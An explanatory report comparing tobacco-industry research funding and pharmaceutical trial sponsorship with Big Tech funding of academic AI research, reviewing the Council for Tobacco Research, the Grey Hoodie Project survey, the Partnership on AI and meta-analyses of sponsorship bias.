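# Tobacco and Pharmaceutical Research Sponsorship as Analogies for Big Tech Funding of AI Research

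## How tobacco and drug companies came to fund research on their own products

Cigarette makers funded research on their own products from 1954 until the end of the 1990s, largely through a council that gave grants to university scientists. Drug makers still pay for most trials of new medicines. Doctors, historians and courts have spent decades examining how this money affected the findings. Large technology companies now fund a good deal of academic research on artificial intelligence, including work on the harms AI may cause. Critics of that funding cite the tobacco and drug cases, which raises the question of whether it could distort AI research as tobacco money may have distorted health research.

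Sponsorship bias is a systematic tilt of research questions, results or conclusions toward the funder's interests. A single favourable study is not evidence of bias, because the product may be as good as the study found. Researchers can detect the bias only by comparing many studies with different funders.

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a second interest, such as funding, could sway a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) uses a similar definition from the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government: "a set of circumstances that creates a risk". A scientist with a company grant therefore has a conflict of interest even if she would have written the same paper without it. Anyone with access to grant records can count conflicts, but measuring bias is much harder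 because it requires some idea of what the research would have found under another sponsor.

Bias in results is different from bias in the choice of questions. Results are biased when a company tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival's drug and reports that its own works better. A biased choice of questions can mislead readers even if every answer is correct. Suppose a cigarette company paid for a hundred sound studies of inherited risk in lung cancer and none on smoke. Each study would pass peer review and could be replicated, but someone who read all hundred would still blame genes for too much of the disease. To detect this bias, a critic has to notice which studies are missing.

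### The cigarette makers' research council

Between 1950 and 1952, scientists published population studies and animal experiments linking smoking to cancer. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then a leading source of medical information for the American public, reported the findings in "Cancer by the Carton". By 1954, demand for cigarettes was falling for the first time since the Great Depression, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), a paper that compares Big Tech with Big Tobacco.

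The fullest account of what the companies did next comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003), a filing in the government's racketeering suit against the industry. The Department was arguing a case, but it quotes the companies and their advisers at length. In December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, sent telegrams to the heads of the other large manufacturers, and on December 14 they met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, also sent representatives. The firm wrote in an early planning memorandum, "There is only one problem -- confidence, and how to establish it". On December 24 it proposed that the companies form a joint committee to sponsor independent research on smoking and health, and announce it both as news and in advertisements. The companies accepted four days later.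 Liggett, one of the large manufacturers, stayed out because it thought it best to ignore the controversy.

The companies' announcement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", appeared on January 4, 1954, as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The companies described the experiments on mice as inconclusive, denied there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and declared their products "not injurious to health". They also accepted a responsibility for people's health that came before every other business consideration, and pledged money for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a scientist of national standing and advised by a board of outside scientists.

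The industry's denial and its pledge to fund research supported each other, because a company paying for more research has a reason to call the question open. In its filing, the Justice Department traces this "open question" position through the next forty years of industry statements.

The sugar industry set up its own research foundation in 1943, before cigarette makers did, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director.

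Respectable scientists were harder to recruit. The committee meant to appoint a scientific director and let him help choose the advisory board, but candidates were reluctant to be associated with it. The organisers therefore recruited the board first, hoping that scientists would feel more comfortable in a group. They invited nine, and seven accepted; the two who declined both had connections with the National Cancer Institute. The board then chose one of its own members, Clarence Cook Little, as director. Little was a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society.

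In 1964 the committee took the name Council for Tobacco Research. It had no laboratories and paid scientists at universities, hospitals and institutes to do the work. Harmon McAllister, the council's last scientific director, testified for the companies in the same suit. According to *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.*, the council made 1,335 grants to about 1,200 investigators at some 300 institutions from 1954 to 1999, and their work led to at least 6,400 publications, most of them in peer-reviewed journals. McAllister put the cost of the research at about $317 million, not adjusted for inflation.

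By the Justice Department's count, the companies paid a larger sum, $473 million, into the council's general fund up to October 1999, of which Philip Morris supplied about $190 million. That total covers payments for every purpose, whereas McAllister counted only the money the council paid out for research. The two figures suggest that roughly a third of the general fund was spent on something other than research. Neither includes a further $18 million that the companies paid into a separate fund for what the council called Special Projects.

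The companies' own lawyers and managers sometimes described the council as a publicity campaign rather than a scientific body. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, wrote that the committee "was conceived as a public relations gesture" and had worked as one, however clean its advisory board and grants might be. McAllister defended the grants, testifying that outside scientists rated the applications and that in his time the council's directors, who represented the tobacco companies, had no say in which ones succeeded. He acknowledged that lawyers reviewed some applications for several years after 1978, and that until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive.

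Yeaman and McAllister could both be right. A grant programme can fund honest biology and still serve as publicity, especially when, as here, most of that biology has little to do with smoking. Scientists argued over this while the grants were still available. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, published in *Science*, reported on interviews with scores of researchers. Defenders of the funding said that it came without conditions, went to peer-reviewed work, and supported young scientists when federal grants were scarce. Critics replied that even a fully independent researcher could help the industry claim that scientists had doubts about the dangers of smoking.

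Lawsuits in the United States in the 1990s settled much of the argument about tobacco companies' motives by forcing their internal papers into the open, and the University of California, San Francisco, now keeps the papers in a public digital library, as *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* describes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research on these papers to 1995 and credits it with changing how people in tobacco control saw dealings with the industry. Without the papers, outsiders would have known what the council paid for but could only have guessed why, which is roughly the position of anyone who studies AI companies' grants today.

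Litigation also ended the council. In June 1997 the companies agreed with several state attorneys general to disband it if Congress passed a law, and the council stopped approving new grants. Congress did not pass the law, but in May 1998 the companies settled a suit by Minnesota on terms that required the council to cease operations. It formally dissolved on November 6, 1998. Later that month the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, five territories and Washington, D.C., which the American Cancer Society's *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998* summarises. The agreement required the industry to shut the council and two sister bodies, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research.

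In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the racketeering suit that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than half a century, and that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. However, she found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Her ruling also barred the companies from re-creating the three dissolved bodies in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the liability of all the defendants except the council and the Tobacco Institute, neither of which still operated.

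### Drug companies and the trials the law requires

Drug companies also profit from research that favours their products, and the trials they sponsor do tend to favour them. But because their products can heal, they can gain a great deal from an honest trial of a good drug, whereas an honest study of smoking and lung cancer could only hurt a cigarette maker. A favourable result from a drug company may therefore be biased or true, and finding out which takes work that was seldom needed with tobacco research.

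No law required cigarette makers to fund cancer research, but since 1962 US law has required drug manufacturers to show through adequate and well-controlled studies that a new drug is effective, in addition to being safe. The Food and Drug Administration must approve the drug before the company can sell it, and European regulators set a similar condition. The company pays for the trials, usually designs them, and submits the data to the regulator.

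As a result, company trials are the main evidence on most new medicines. Doctors could discard every study the tobacco council paid for and still know that smoking causes lung cancer, because other scientists had found it out. Without company-funded trials, they would lose most of what they know about recent drugs. Industry also has a far larger role in medicine than the council ever had. Fugh-Berman reports that in 2007 industry paid for 58% of biomedical research in the United States, compared with 33% for the federal government, and that most of industry's money went to studies in patients. In a survey of 3,080 academic life scientists that year, 53% had some kind of relationship with industry.

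The legal duty to run trials covers only the uses a company wants approved. Once a drug is on sale, doctors may lawfully prescribe it for other conditions, although the company may not promote it for them. For example, according to Fugh-Berman, doctors paid by Wyeth, which made the menopause hormone pill Prempro, told medical meetings that such hormones prevented heart disease and dementia. No randomised trial that measured those diseases supported the claim, and the doctors relied on weaker evidence, including animal experiments and cell cultures. The US government's National Institutes of Health then paid for the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of hormone therapy in 26,000 women, which found that hormones did not prevent heart attacks in healthy women and raised the risk of stroke and blood clots.

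Regulation did not keep drug companies honest about their approved drugs either. In June 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay the US government $3 billion to settle allegations that it had failed to report harmful effects of its diabetes drug Avandia and had promoted two antidepressants for unapproved uses. Still, courts could close the tobacco council without harming medicine, whereas ending company drug trials would first require finding someone else to run them.

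### The AI companies and the research they pay for

Big Tech means large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The categories overlap, since Google owns DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic are much younger than the Big Tech firms and sell little besides AI. AI ethics research covers the present social effects of AI, such as unfair treatment, surveillance and accountability. A typical study might test whether a hiring program marks down applications from women. AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent severe harm from capable ones. A safety researcher might test whether a model will deceive the people supervising it. Some projects belong to both fields.

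Abdalla and Abdalla applied the tobacco comparison to AI ethics research. Extending it to safety research requires further argument, because it is less obvious which findings a frontier developer would want.

*Academic collaborations and public health* (Urai, 2026) applies the history of Dutch universities' tobacco partnerships to their present ties with fossil fuel companies, whose products people find harder to give up. Urai observes that many academics see an irreconcilable conflict between the tobacco industry and public health, yet many universities defend working with fossil fuel companies if the work is linked to the energy transition.

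The drug industry is the closer precedent for AI in two respects. Like a drug, an AI model has uses that people would miss, and its developer holds much of the evidence on how it behaves. But AI companies' grants to university researchers look more like those of the Council for Tobacco Research, because the companies choose to make them, set the amount and can stop when they like.

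## The 2021 comparison of Big Tech with Big Tobacco and the money it counted

The tobacco comparison reached a wide audience in computer science through *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a paper by the brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla. Mohamed was finishing a doctorate at the University of Toronto and Moustafa was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School when they put it online in October 2020. They published the final version at a conference on AI and ethics in May 2021. The title plays on Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's covert campaign to recruit scientists who would oppose rules on second-hand smoke.

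Abdalla and Abdalla count 14 companies as Big Tech: Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Uber, the chip makers Intel and Nvidia, the Asian firms Samsung, Alibaba and Huawei, and two companies that work only on AI, OpenAI and Element AI. They chose the companies through discussions and a vote among other people. They left out companies such as Oracle, Sony and Netflix, and point out that a longer list could only have strengthened their conclusions.

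### Four uses of research money

The brothers drew on histories of the tobacco industry for four reasons a company might pay universities: to improve its public image, influence what universities decide, influence what individual scientists study, and find academics who will take its side. For each reason they paired cases from tobacco with cases from technology, though some pairs are much more alike than others.

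The comparison holds fairly well for funding used to improve a company's public image. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over the harm done by cigarettes, tobacco lawyers showed the jury a list of all the universities and medical schools that the Council for Tobacco Research had supported, as proof that the companies behaved responsibly. Most of the grants had nothing to do with smoking, but the jurors only had to recognise the names.

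For technology, the brothers cite Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Senate in April 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg promised that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections and that Facebook would have no prior control over what they published. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity*, Mohamed Abdalla doubted that academics could be independent of Facebook if the company chose them, paid them and could dismiss them.

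Imperial Tobacco stopped sponsoring an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The brothers found no technology company punishing a university in this way, but they do show that technology companies are widely involved in the field's institutions. At least two of the 14 companies have been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation. The Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry, has said little about its funders' ethical problems, although the brothers allow that it may have other reasons for keeping quiet.

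The brothers' evidence on scientists' choice of questions comes mostly from inside Google. In December 2020 Reuters reported on leaked documents that told the company's researchers to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations staff on certain topics. Those researchers were Google employees, and the brothers only suggest that Google might vet its grants to outside academics in a similar way. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy explains in *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* that a company could influence outsiders without such vetting. A company may understand privacy differently from consumer advocates, and it can choose to fund privacy proposals that share its definition.

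As an example of finding receptive academics, the brothers report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Their source is a campaign group's investigation of Google's academic funding, published by the Tech Transparency Project. It lists 330 papers from 2005 to 2017 on policy matters of interest to Google, all with some funding link to the company. Google had paid the academics directly in 54% of cases, and in nearly two-thirds of all cases the academics did not disclose the Google money.

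In *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, Google called the count highly misleading because it included work supported by any organisation that Google had joined or given money to. That objection can apply to at most the 46% of papers with an indirect link. Google also complained that Oracle, a competitor, had funded the campaign group. The Abdallas found this amusing because Google was asking readers to distrust research based on who had paid for it.

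### The Partnership on AI

The brothers compare the tobacco council mainly with the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 to study AI's effects on society and draw up best practices. VentureBeat reported that by late 2020 the partnership had more than 100 participating organisations, including Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union.

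Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership, gave an inside account in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked its academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would expand the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such algorithms outright, based on their own research. The draft statement treated the algorithms' flaws as technical problems that better data could solve. One colleague wrote that neither the ACLU nor MIT had any power in the Partnership and that their membership served to legitimize it. The researchers urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to withdraw the lab from the Partnership. He agreed in private that the Partnership watered down what they tried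 to say, but the lab stayed.

The staff responded to the criticism by noting in the final statement that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considers this an easy concession, because none of the Partnership's major firms sold software for pretrial decisions. But for the same reason, those firms had little to gain directly from a weak statement. If they had an interest, it was in the general principle that governments should fix controversial AI systems rather than ban them. Ochigame supports this with the example of facial recognition, which all five founding firms worked on. San Francisco and three other cities banned its use by local government, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington State for a milder law requiring tests for bias.

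Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in 2020 because it had not seen the group change its corporate members' attitudes. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing the behaviour of large companies takes time. The complaints from former members and insiders resemble the way tobacco companies benefited from the reputations of respected institutions. They fit the council's main business of funding university laboratory research less well, since Ochigame's evidence is about a policy statement.

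Ochigame's account also complicates the idea that five companies bought a field. The $27 million fund that supported AI ethics projects at MIT and Harvard got most of its money from two individuals, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. The article discloses that Omidyar also funds The Intercept. Ochigame concedes that some of the resulting research is useful and nuanced. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprint the article in *Economies of Virtue*, a collection on the same theme, that technology firms support ethics research partly to earn a good reputation.

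### What the survey counted

The brothers also counted how many academics had taken company money. They covered the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and relied on what each professor had posted online, mainly CVs. They checked whether any of the 14 companies had ever given the professor a grant or award, paid for any of the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral training, or employed the professor, including as a consultant or intern. They counted a professor as an ethics author if he or she had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

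When a professor's website had too little information, the brothers recorded the answer as unknown. They treated published CVs as complete, so they recorded a no for a professor who left a company grant off the list. Their percentages leave out the unknowns. The last two columns of this table include them, first as if none of these professors had received company money and then as if all had.

| Group | Direct company funding, where known | Share | If no unknowns had it | If all unknowns had it |
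|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 77 of 149 | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| Faculty working on AI | 48 of 83 | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| Ethics authors | 19 of 33 | 58% | 39% | 71% |

If the CVs are accurate, the true figure for ethics authors at these universities is therefore between 39% and 71%. Professors who post full CVs may be more or less likely to have ties than those who don't. When the brothers also counted training and employment, they found ties for 125 of 148 professors (84%) and 32 of 33 ethics authors (97%). If the professors whose ties are unknown had none, these shares would fall to 47% and 65%.

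The brothers stress that the share rises from 52% for all faculty to 58% for ethics authors. But it is also 58% for AI faculty in general, as WIRED's *Many Top AI Researchers Get Financial Backing From Big Tech* (2020) reported. Among computer scientists who don't work on AI, it is 44% (29 of 66). Companies were evidently paying for AI expertise, and the survey contains no evidence that they sought out people who write about ethics. The brothers included the AI group because they suspected that working on AI could be a confounding factor. On the broader measure, ethics authors do look more entangled than AI faculty, at 97% against 88%, but in a group of 33 that gap is about three people.

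The brothers also counted money of any size from any point in a career. A small award from 2003 counts the same as a large grant that pays for a professor's current laboratory. Most journals would not ask an author to declare the old award, so many of the ties in the survey are probably too old to require disclosure. The brothers write that 58% of ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", but their data don't separate current funding from past funding.

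The brothers also counted opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science*. They searched for commentary published since 2015 that combined "machine learning" with words such as "fairness", "bias" and "ethics". They discarded pieces by the journals' own journalists and kept the 17 that dealt with AI's social impact. In 10 of them (59%), at least one author had at some time been financially involved with one of the listed companies. A piece with many authors was therefore more likely to count.

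None of these figures measures sponsorship bias. The brothers did not examine what the professors had concluded, or whether those with company money were more favorable to the companies than those without. The survey could hardly have supported such a test for ethics authors, because only one of them had no ties on the broad measure. A comparison based on direct grants would have set 19 people with grants against 14 without, most of whom had other ties to the industry.

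The harm may not appear in individual papers. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who was about to join Berkeley's faculty, told a panel at NeurIPS in 2020 that one person might be able to keep funding from influencing their work. But if many people took money from the same source, she expected the whole community to drift toward work that serves that source. The survey makes it plausible that many researchers at these four universities do share a funding source.

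Later authors have tended to quote the figures without their limits. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, cite the survey as showing that a "large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American departments have had Big Tech funding. The figure was 58% of those with known funding, and one of the four universities is Canadian. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, write that the large majority of computer science faculty have received money from Big Tech or worked for it. They again leave out the faculty whose funding is unknown, and they don't mention that the survey covered only four elite universities.

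### What the brothers conceded, and how readers took it

Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove the companies intend to influence academia, because no lawsuit has exposed technology firms' documents about their grants as lawsuits exposed the tobacco industry's. They argue that companies can influence academia without intending to, because a researcher who depends on a company's money, or spends years around its people, may come to share its view of which problems matter.

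They also accept that most people think Big Tech has done more good than harm, and that harm from a recommendation algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. They admit that four elite universities can't represent all of academia. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he had interned at Google and received part of his funding from the Vector Institute.

The brothers concede that they chose tobacco partly for its effect on readers. When they showed early drafts to colleagues, many grew defensive and could not see how funding might sway research, or trusted peer review to catch any problem. Mentioning tobacco made people engage more critically. The brothers have a good answer on peer review, which is that medicine and public health have it too, and people in those fields did not regard it as a solution to tobacco money. But readers who recoil from tobacco are also reacting to a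 deadly product and to companies that lied about it, and neither is relevant to a Google research award. The record of drug company trials would have made the same point about money and peer review without those associations.

Some academics strongly disliked the paper. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reported that reviewers at another conference had rejected it as "conspiratorial". Abdalla agreed that it divided readers but thought events had since confirmed its argument. A leaked document in October 2020 showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" against European competition rules, and in December Timnit Gebru, who had worked on AI ethics at the company, said it had fired her for resisting efforts to suppress her research. These episodes are evidence of how Google treats critical findings and policy threats, but they do not show how its university grants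 affect the people who receive them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Abdalla said that he did not mean to question any researcher's integrity and that the problem lies in the incentives.

Casper and colleagues have since used the comparison against politicians and academics who want more evidence before governments regulate AI. They argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by asking for more research. They also report that five of the 17 people who wrote one appeal for more evidence on AI had company affiliations that the article did not list. Readers can check this failure of disclosure, but it does not determine whether the appeal is right about evidence.

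### The FAccT conference and a company-funded audit

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is the main venue for research on the harms of algorithms. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that it had Big Tech sponsorship in each of its first three years. Google sponsored it every year, and Microsoft and Facebook sponsored it in two years each. Young and colleagues call companies its primary sponsors, but in the lists they give, companies made up five of 11 sponsors in 2019 and six of 11 in 2021. The other sponsors included charities such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The lists don't include how much each sponsor gave.

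Young and colleagues cite a stronger example, a paper that the conference accepted in 2021. Pymetrics sold software that scores job applicants on how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff. It paid a team at Northeastern University to audit the software and gave the researchers access to its source code. The software passed the test, which followed a guideline in US employment law under which a selection method is suspect if it picks any group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Four of the paper's eight authors, including Pymetrics's chief executive, worked for the company, which then advertised the product as independently audited.

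The auditors disclosed all of this in the published version and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues object that the company set the scope, which kept other ideas of fairness out of the test, and they doubt that the auditors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They do not claim that the result was wrong. Reviewers probably knew little about the relationship, because the conference hid authors' names from them and did not require full funding disclosure at that stage. The case is much closer to a drug company's trial than to a tobacco council grant, because a firm paid academics to test the product it was selling. But Pymetrics was a small vendor, not part of Big Tech, and the case is a single paper. Young and colleagues also disclose a social relationship with the founder of one of its competitors.

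### Counting papers instead of professors

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) covers a larger sample, 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, and identifies funders from the acknowledgements. The industry-funded share was under 1% in 1998 and 4% in 2016, peaked at 11% in 2020, and fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half the papers, and about 40% named no funder.

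The much lower figure of a tenth of papers is compatible with the Abdallas' 58% of AI professors, because a professor who once held a Google award may write dozens of papers with government funding. The acknowledgements also leave out a good deal of support, since authors sometimes forget to name a funder and seldom mention free computing or access to data.

Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funder. Gnewuch and Ruas say that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. Those percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The h5-index doesn't grow in proportion to the size of a group, so this calculation favors the smallest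 group, which is industry's, and the medians are a more reliable comparison.

Even the medians are weak evidence of the funding's effect, because companies may fund researchers who are already prominent, and many papers have to cite tools that companies release, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The correlation between type of funding and citations was 0.133, which Gnewuch and Ruas describe as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The usual measure of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%. Their claim that industry-funded research is insular is also weaker than it sounds. Industry-funded papers do cite one another slightly more than other papers cite them, but papers in the other two groups have an even stronger tendency to cite their own group.

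Academics also depend on companies in ways that grant records don't show. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) took a random sample of 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model, nearly always one that industry had produced. Among the models, datasets and earlier results that these papers relied on most, the majority of those dating from 2022 came from industry, although companies contributed to only 13.3% of the field's papers that year. They state that this does not prove capture, and they see no easy way to tell capture from useful collaboration without documents showing intent or a version of the field that developed without company models.

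All these counts are becoming outdated. Gnewuch and Ruas published theirs in December 2025, but their data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they leave out everything the AI companies have paid for since. Their database also did not cover NeurIPS, so they used another conference instead.

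## How far sponsorship shifts published results in medicine

Since at least the 1990s, medical researchers have grouped studies of similar questions by who funded them and compared the findings.

The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence by searching for every relevant study and, where possible, combining the numbers. The 2017 edition, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.17 to 1.37. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

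These figures are risk ratios, which divide the share of company-sponsored studies that are favourable by the share of independent studies that are. If half of all independent studies favoured a product, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company-sponsored studies did. That is a moderate shift, and most of the favourable company studies in this example would have been favourable under any sponsor. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, still cites the figure of 1.34 as evidence.

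The evidence on harms is much thinner. Only four of the 75 papers allowed a comparison, and the risk ratio of 1.37 had a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so company studies could have been either more or less likely to report reassuring findings. Fugh-Berman describes a stark case from laboratory research on whether a class of anaemia drugs could encourage tumours to grow. Of 34 studies by researchers without industry funding, 32 found that the drugs set off cell signals that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers funded or employed by the manufacturers reported such signals. However, in 2013 Fugh-Berman considered it an open question whether the drugs made tumours progress in patients.

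### Risk ratios, odds ratios and an 88-fold difference

Some studies of sponsorship report numbers far larger than 1.3, often because they use odds ratios. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials published from 2019 onward, and industry had paid for all or part of 409 of them. The researchers recorded whether the conclusion of each abstract favoured the industry-sponsored treatment.

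| Funding | Favourable | Not favourable | Share favourable | Odds of a favourable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | 279 | 24 | 92.1% | 11.6 to 1 |
| Industry and others | 85 | 21 | 80.2% | 4.0 to 1 |

The risk ratio is 92.1% divided by 80.2%, or 1.15. The odds are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of unfavourable ones, which is 279/24 in the first group and 85/21 in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.9.

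The two measures differ because the odds ratio also reflects the difference in unfavourable conclusions. Unfavourable conclusions made up 19.8% of the trials with mixed funding and 7.9% of those with industry funding alone, a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying this by the risk ratio of 1.15 gives the odds ratio of 2.9. When an outcome is rare, this extra factor is close to 1. If 2% of one group and 1% of another had favourable conclusions, the risk ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio 2.02. But favourable conclusions are common in published trials, so reading 2.9 as "nearly three times as likely" is badly mistaken, since a share of 80% can't triple.

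*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* is a smaller study, covering 82 trials of antibody drugs. Conclusions favoured the drug in 78.5% of the trials that companies funded fully and 68.8% of those they funded partly. The risk ratio of 1.14 is almost the same as for the most-cited trials, but the odds ratio of about 1.7 is much lower because both groups had a larger share of unfavourable conclusions.

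Every trial in both comparisons had industry money, so they can show only that sole industry funding is associated with more favourable conclusions than shared funding. They cannot show how company trials compare with independent ones. Siena and colleagues had no independent group for comparison, because nearly all the remaining trials in their sample tested no industry-sponsored treatment. Their sample may also have been unusually favourable, since doctors have more reason to cite a trial of a treatment that worked. They state that their results do not necessarily prove industry bias.

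The best-known estimate in this literature comes from tobacco research. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) analysed 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors rated the reviews' quality without knowing who had written them or what the hypotheses were. Authors with tobacco industry ties had written 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of reaching that conclusion were 88.4 times as high for reviews by authors with industry ties (confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). No other factor tested was associated with the conclusion.

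That does not mean that authors with tobacco ties were 88 times as likely to call passive smoking harmless. Authors without ties wrote ten of the 39 reassuring reviews and at most 77 of the 106 reviews overall, so at least 13% of their reviews were reassuring. Even if every review by an author with ties was reassuring, the unadjusted risk ratio could be no higher than about 7.7 (100% divided by 13%). That upper limit is still far above Cochrane's 1.3. The tobacco companies may have produced the difference without changing anyone's mind, by supporting people who already doubted the evidence.

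### Which company paid

Barnes and Bero could treat cigarette makers' money as a single influence because all the companies wanted the same answer about passive smoking. Drug companies, however, often want opposite answers, since each hopes to show that its product beats a rival's.

Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, studied 192 randomised trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a different kind of drug. The 95 trials that declared industry funding did not differ significantly from all the others in how often their results or conclusions favoured the test drug, defined as the newer statin.

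They then looked only at the 95 industry-funded trials and asked whether the money came from the company that made the test drug. When it did, the odds ratio was 20 for favourable results and 35 for favourable conclusions. The "industry" category had combined companies that wanted the test drug to win with companies that wanted it to lose, so their effects could cancel out. The estimates are imprecise, with intervals of about 4 to 93 for results and 7 to 168 for conclusions, but even the low ends are substantial. The evidence is also weaker because 37% of all the trials disclosed no funding source, so the comparison group probably contained some company trials.

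Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, found a similar pattern in 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews funded by sweetener makers reached conclusions favourable to the drinks, while all four funded by the sugar and water industries reached unfavourable ones. Of the 23 reviews with no declared industry funding, 15 were favourable. The groups are tiny, but general optimism about products among industry-funded reviewers is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the reviews funded by competitors were all unfavourable.

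Authors can also have interests of their own, separate from the study's funding. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, cites a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive result were 3.2 times as high when an author had a financial tie. The odds ratio was 3.6 after adjustment for who funded the trial, so company funding did not explain the association. In another study the guide cites, 30% of authors on trials without industry funding had undisclosed conflicts, as did 50% of authors on industry-funded trials. Researchers who sort trials by declared ties will therefore misclassify some of them, which usually makes trials with and without ties look more alike than they are.

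### Rosier conclusions from similar results

A trial's results are its measurements, such as how far patients' cholesterol fell. Its conclusions are the authors' interpretation of those measurements, including whether they recommend the drug. Busy doctors may read little beyond the abstract's conclusion, so a sponsor can benefit from a generous conclusion even if every number in the paper is right.

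In the Cochrane review, conclusions agreed with results less often in company-sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, 95% CI 0.70 to 0.98). Only six of the review's 75 papers had compared conclusions with results.

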